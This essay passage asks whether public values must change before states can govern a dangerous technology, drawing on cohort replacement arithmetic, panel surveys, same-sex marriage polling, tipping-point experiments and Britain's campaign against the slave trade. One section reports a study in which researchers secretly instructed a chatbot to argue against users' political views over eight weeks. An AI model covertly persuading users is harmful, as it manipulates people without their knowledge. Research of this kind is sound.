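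Even if the argument is sound, the values-first view could still be true. New values could be both necessary and slow to form, in which case the world would get no effective rules in time. The argument is about strategy, and its strength depends on how slowly values change.

### Cohort replacement

In *Cultural Evolution*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that people's values depend on how secure their survival seems. When survival seems uncertain, they unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders. After the Second World War, economic growth, welfare states and peace between the major powers allowed much of a generation in rich countries to grow up taking survival for granted. These people cared more about free expression and gender equality, were more tolerant of foreigners, and were less willing to fight for their country. These values are close to those the values-first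 view requires.

On this account, most of the change comes from cohort replacement. Adults largely keep the values they grew up with, and the average shifts as older generations die and younger ones take their place. The yearly rise in support for a value is

r × (n − l)

where r is the share of adults replaced each year, n the share of newcomers who hold the value, and l the share of those leaving who held it. If 2% of adults are replaced yearly, and 70% of newcomers but 30% of those leaving hold the value, support rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points a year. A rise of 20 points, enough to turn 40% support into 60%, takes 25 years.

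| Newcomers who hold the value | Leavers who held it | Rise per year | Time for 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.2 points | 100 years |
| 70% | 30% | 0.8 points | 25 years |
| 100% | 0% | 2 points | 10 years |

The last row shows the fastest change that generational replacement alone could produce at this rate, and no real generation is so unanimous. The 25-year figure is also a little optimistic, because it assumes that the gap between young and old stays at 40 points, when in practice it tends to narrow as more supportive generations reach old age. Replacement also requires the young to differ from the old in the right direction, and Inglehart's theory gives no reason to expect that of a generation that grows up afraid.

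Inglehart's evidence on the order of events gives some support to the view that values must change first. He reports that norms about gender and sexuality had been changing for fifty years, while the matching changes in law and public life were recent. Similar values had also spread in many authoritarian countries before the wave of new democracies around 1990. But some of those countries became democracies only once the threat of Soviet intervention had gone, so the new values were not enough on their own. These changes also took place within countries, where a public can press its own government, while a treaty needs the consent of other governments too.

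### Do adults change their minds?

Generational replacement determines how fast public values change only if adults rarely change their values permanently. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested this on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. The survey interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years.

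Suppose a woman gives a different answer at her second interview. If she has really changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled view and merely misread the question or was influenced by that week's news, her first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

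where α is a constant and β measures how consistent people's answers are. If views are settled, φ is 0.5, and it rises towards 1 the more that changes last. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, including many on race, gender and civil liberties, there was no evidence of lasting change at all.

Interviewers asked 2,259 people in three interviews whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 changed their answer between the first two. If none of them had really changed their minds, about 129 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview by chance, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably a slight undercount, because the 129 would also include some people who had really changed their minds. If everyone who had really changed kept the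 new answer, and the rest of the 257 split evenly between the two answers, then 37 people had really changed, still under 2% of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated that less than 1% of people changed their views lastingly over two years on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. If 2% did and all moved in the same direction, this would add about 1 point a year to the 0.8 points from replacement and shorten the 25 years to about 11. In practice, people move in both directions, so the time would shorten by less.

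The method cannot detect an event that moves everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, which is roughly what a worldwide moral awakening would do. Four years is also a short part of a life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes and values shift after major life transitions. But people go through these transitions at different times, so the shifts are unlikely to happen across a whole country at once.

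Kiley and Vaisey also found that changes in public behaviour, such as joining a party or going to church, were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes. They suggest that institutions and social ties help keep a new habit in place, as Langer would have expected.

### Same-sex marriage

Gay rights were the most striking exception in Kiley and Vaisey's study, as all six questions on the subject showed some lasting change among individuals. Support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). That is an average of 1.7 points a year, about twice the rate in the worked example.

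This was arguably a change in values as well as in opinion about one law. The share of Americans who thought gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. Many people who already valued equality seem to have extended it to a group they had left out. Writers who think values must change first hope people will extend it to foreigners too.

Kiley and Vaisey point to political leaders as a reason opinion on same-sex marriage changed so fast. President Obama and other leading Democrats came out in support during those years, and some Republicans joined them. Views on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal, but mostly through cohort replacement. How easily people can talk about a subject may also affect how fast opinions change. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) finds that replacement explains more of the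 change on sensitive issues.

According to Inglehart, tolerance of gay people first grew slowly, as younger generations replaced older ones. Once tolerance seemed to be the dominant view, the pressure to conform began to work in gay people's favour instead of against them, and attitudes changed much faster. If he is right, the fast change depended on the decades of slow change before it. Concern for foreigners or future generations would then need a similar period of slow growth, unless it is already near the point where pressure to conform would help it spread.

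The change has also partly reversed, with support for same-sex marriage down to 65% by May 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while Democrats hardly changed. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) gives the poll's margin of error as 4 points, so a small change in one year means little, but the national figure has fallen slightly every year since 2023. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. If leaders can help a value spread quickly, they can probably also help reverse it.

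The law on same-sex marriage has so far been steadier than public opinion. The US Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, and in 2025 it declined to reconsider that ruling. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently proposed bans, but most of the bills made little progress.

### Committed minorities

A campaign may not need to persuade a majority one person at a time. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the researchers paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both people typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

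The researchers then added people who were told to insist on a different name. When these newcomers made up less than 25% of a group, they failed, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 31%, most of the others adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of trials, one extra newcomer was enough to turn failure into success.

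This experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but ten small groups cannot establish a general threshold, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money by matching the majority. A voter who comes to value foreigners' lives gets no such payment and may have to give something up. The experiment more closely resembles diplomacy, where governments want to be respectable members of a group. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms tip at about a third of states, which is close to Centola's figure.

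The researchers could also create a committed minority of 25%, but a real movement has to recruit one. If 5% of a country's adults firmly hold a value, reaching 25% by replacement at 0.8 percentage points a year would again take 25 years. A tipping point could greatly shorten the later stages of a change in values, but not the early ones.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Between 1807 and 1867, Britain ended its own slave trade and then forced other countries to end theirs. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) calls this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national income from 1975 to 1996.

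The naval, diplomatic and legal work accounted for only 0.05 of the 1.78 points. Most of the rest was lost business, such as the slave trade and exports to the West Indies, so the total depends on a guess at what that business would have been worth. But Britain certainly gave up a great deal. Its share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, as colonies that still imported slaves expanded.

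The British campaign against slavery was slow, even though public disapproval of slavery came early. Kaufmann and Pape report that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, though this is a historian's judgement, since there were no polls. Hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. Abolitionists founded a national committee in 1787, and in 1791–92 they collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of all adult men. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted to free the slaves in British colonies in 1833. The Atlantic trade ended only in 1867, when Cuba began to enforce its own ban. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition describes a gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it, and in Britain that gap lasted for decades.

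Britain's campaigners against the slave trade were moved by more than concern for Africans. Most were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and saw slavery as part of a general corruption at home. They believed that God would punish England for this corruption, and many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign that he had begun. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make people accept the costs of such a campaign.

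The Dissenters were also few. Their three largest groups made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807, far below Centola's threshold. But after the voting reform of 1832 they were about a fifth of the electorate and often held the balance between the two main parties. A small minority with firm convictions and pivotal votes did more against slavery than the general belief that it was wrong.

Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade is nevertheless the best evidence in this debate that moral conviction can sustain an intrusive policy. British crews stopped and searched other countries' ships, which caused disputes with France and the United States. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Crimean War. The economic historians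 Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that when some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols, ideology was the main factor in how others voted.

But opponents of the slave trade acted on their convictions through institutions and force. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* describes treaties, enforced by national and sometimes international courts, as central to ending the trade. Naval patrols themselves reduced it only modestly. The largest drop came after Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1850, under pressure from British warships that were seizing Brazilian slave ships. No country could put that kind of pressure on a nuclear power today.

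### One open conversation and eight covert weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) bears on whether AI itself could speed up persuasion. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of this second group then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

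The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. Four in ten users in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Those who did were not much persuaded, and the covert group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased. A company or government that wanted to change people's values covertly would probably face the same difficulties.

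The 21-point shift is a change of opinion about basic income. People can change their minds about that policy without caring any more or less about the poor. Velez and colleagues chose the topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they measured the effect immediately after the conversation.

Opinions that shift in one conversation may shift back. In a side experiment, the chatbot made people more favourable to social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could make people more confident. This evidence suggests that chatbots are better at creating doubt than at building the firm convictions that a movement for new values needs.

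### Testing the replies

Opinion can move quickly after a dramatic event. Broadstreet's *Social change* describes how the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 greatly increased support for the Black Lives Matter movement and changed attitudes to the police. But most of the changes in survey answers that Kiley and Vaisey studied did not last.

A shock may also turn people against international cooperation. Inglehart argues that when people feel less secure, they become more hostile to outsiders and readier to follow strong leaders. The spy scare of 1946 made Americans less willing to share control of atomic energy, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five countries to leave the treaty banning landmines. The Cuban missile crisis did help to produce a treaty, but by changing what two leaders wanted rather than what the public valued. The loss of the American colonies helped the abolitionists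 because their explanation for it supported reform. If the first disaster with a technology devastates civilisation, nobody will be able to apply the lesson.

**Early agreements leave time for public values to change.** States have often reached modest agreements without a prior change in their citizens' values, and some came quickly, such as the landmine ban, which took a five-year campaign. If an agreement holds for 25 years, generational replacement at the rate in the worked example could raise support for a stricter one by 20 points.

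An agreement buys time for values to improve, but it can also weaken public demand for further action. After the test ban ended visible fallout, the public largely stopped worrying about the arms race. New rules can also provoke a backlash. *Culture isn't a fossil, it's a fistfight* cites the economist Brian Wheaton's finding that men's support for gender equality fell by 15 points after their state ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of women's equality in the American constitution. But support for same-sex marriage kept rising for years after the Supreme Court's ruling. Buying time is worthwhile whatever happens to values, because the agreement reduces the danger while it lasts.

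Slowing a technology's development gives public values more time to change. If a dangerous technology is 5 years away and the necessary change in values takes 25, developers would have to work at a fifth of their present pace for values to change in time. If values changed as fast as support for same-sex marriage did, a 20-point shift would take about 12 years, and developers would have to work at about two fifths of their present pace.

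Either would be a drastic slowdown, and rival countries would have to accept it with the values they have now. If they can, effective agreement on a dangerous technology doesn't require new values. If they can't, this reply has the same bootstrapping problem as moral enhancement. One country could slow down alone, and most Americans tell pollsters that their AI companies should, but that helps only while the country is well ahead. A writer who thinks values must change first could still consistently support a short pause that states accept out of fear, in the hope that values will change enough to make it permanent.

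**Governance may still need values to change later if it is to last.** This reply accepts that values change slowly, and it fits some of the evidence. Britain's patrols lasted because enough members of Parliament believed in them. The landmine ban lost five member countries when the threat from Russia grew, 28 years after governments signed the treaty. By the worked example's arithmetic, that was long enough for support to rise 20 points. But support does not grow just because time passes, and those five countries had too little of it to keep their governments in the treaty.

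The Montreal Protocol has lasted nearly four decades with trade penalties and payments, so agreements do not always need new values to last. New values may matter more when an agreement conflicts with a country's security, as the landmine ban did. In that case, values have to change before the first serious crisis, and nobody can know when that will be. This version of the view avoids the objection that values change too slowly only by giving up the claim that they must change before states can agree on anything.
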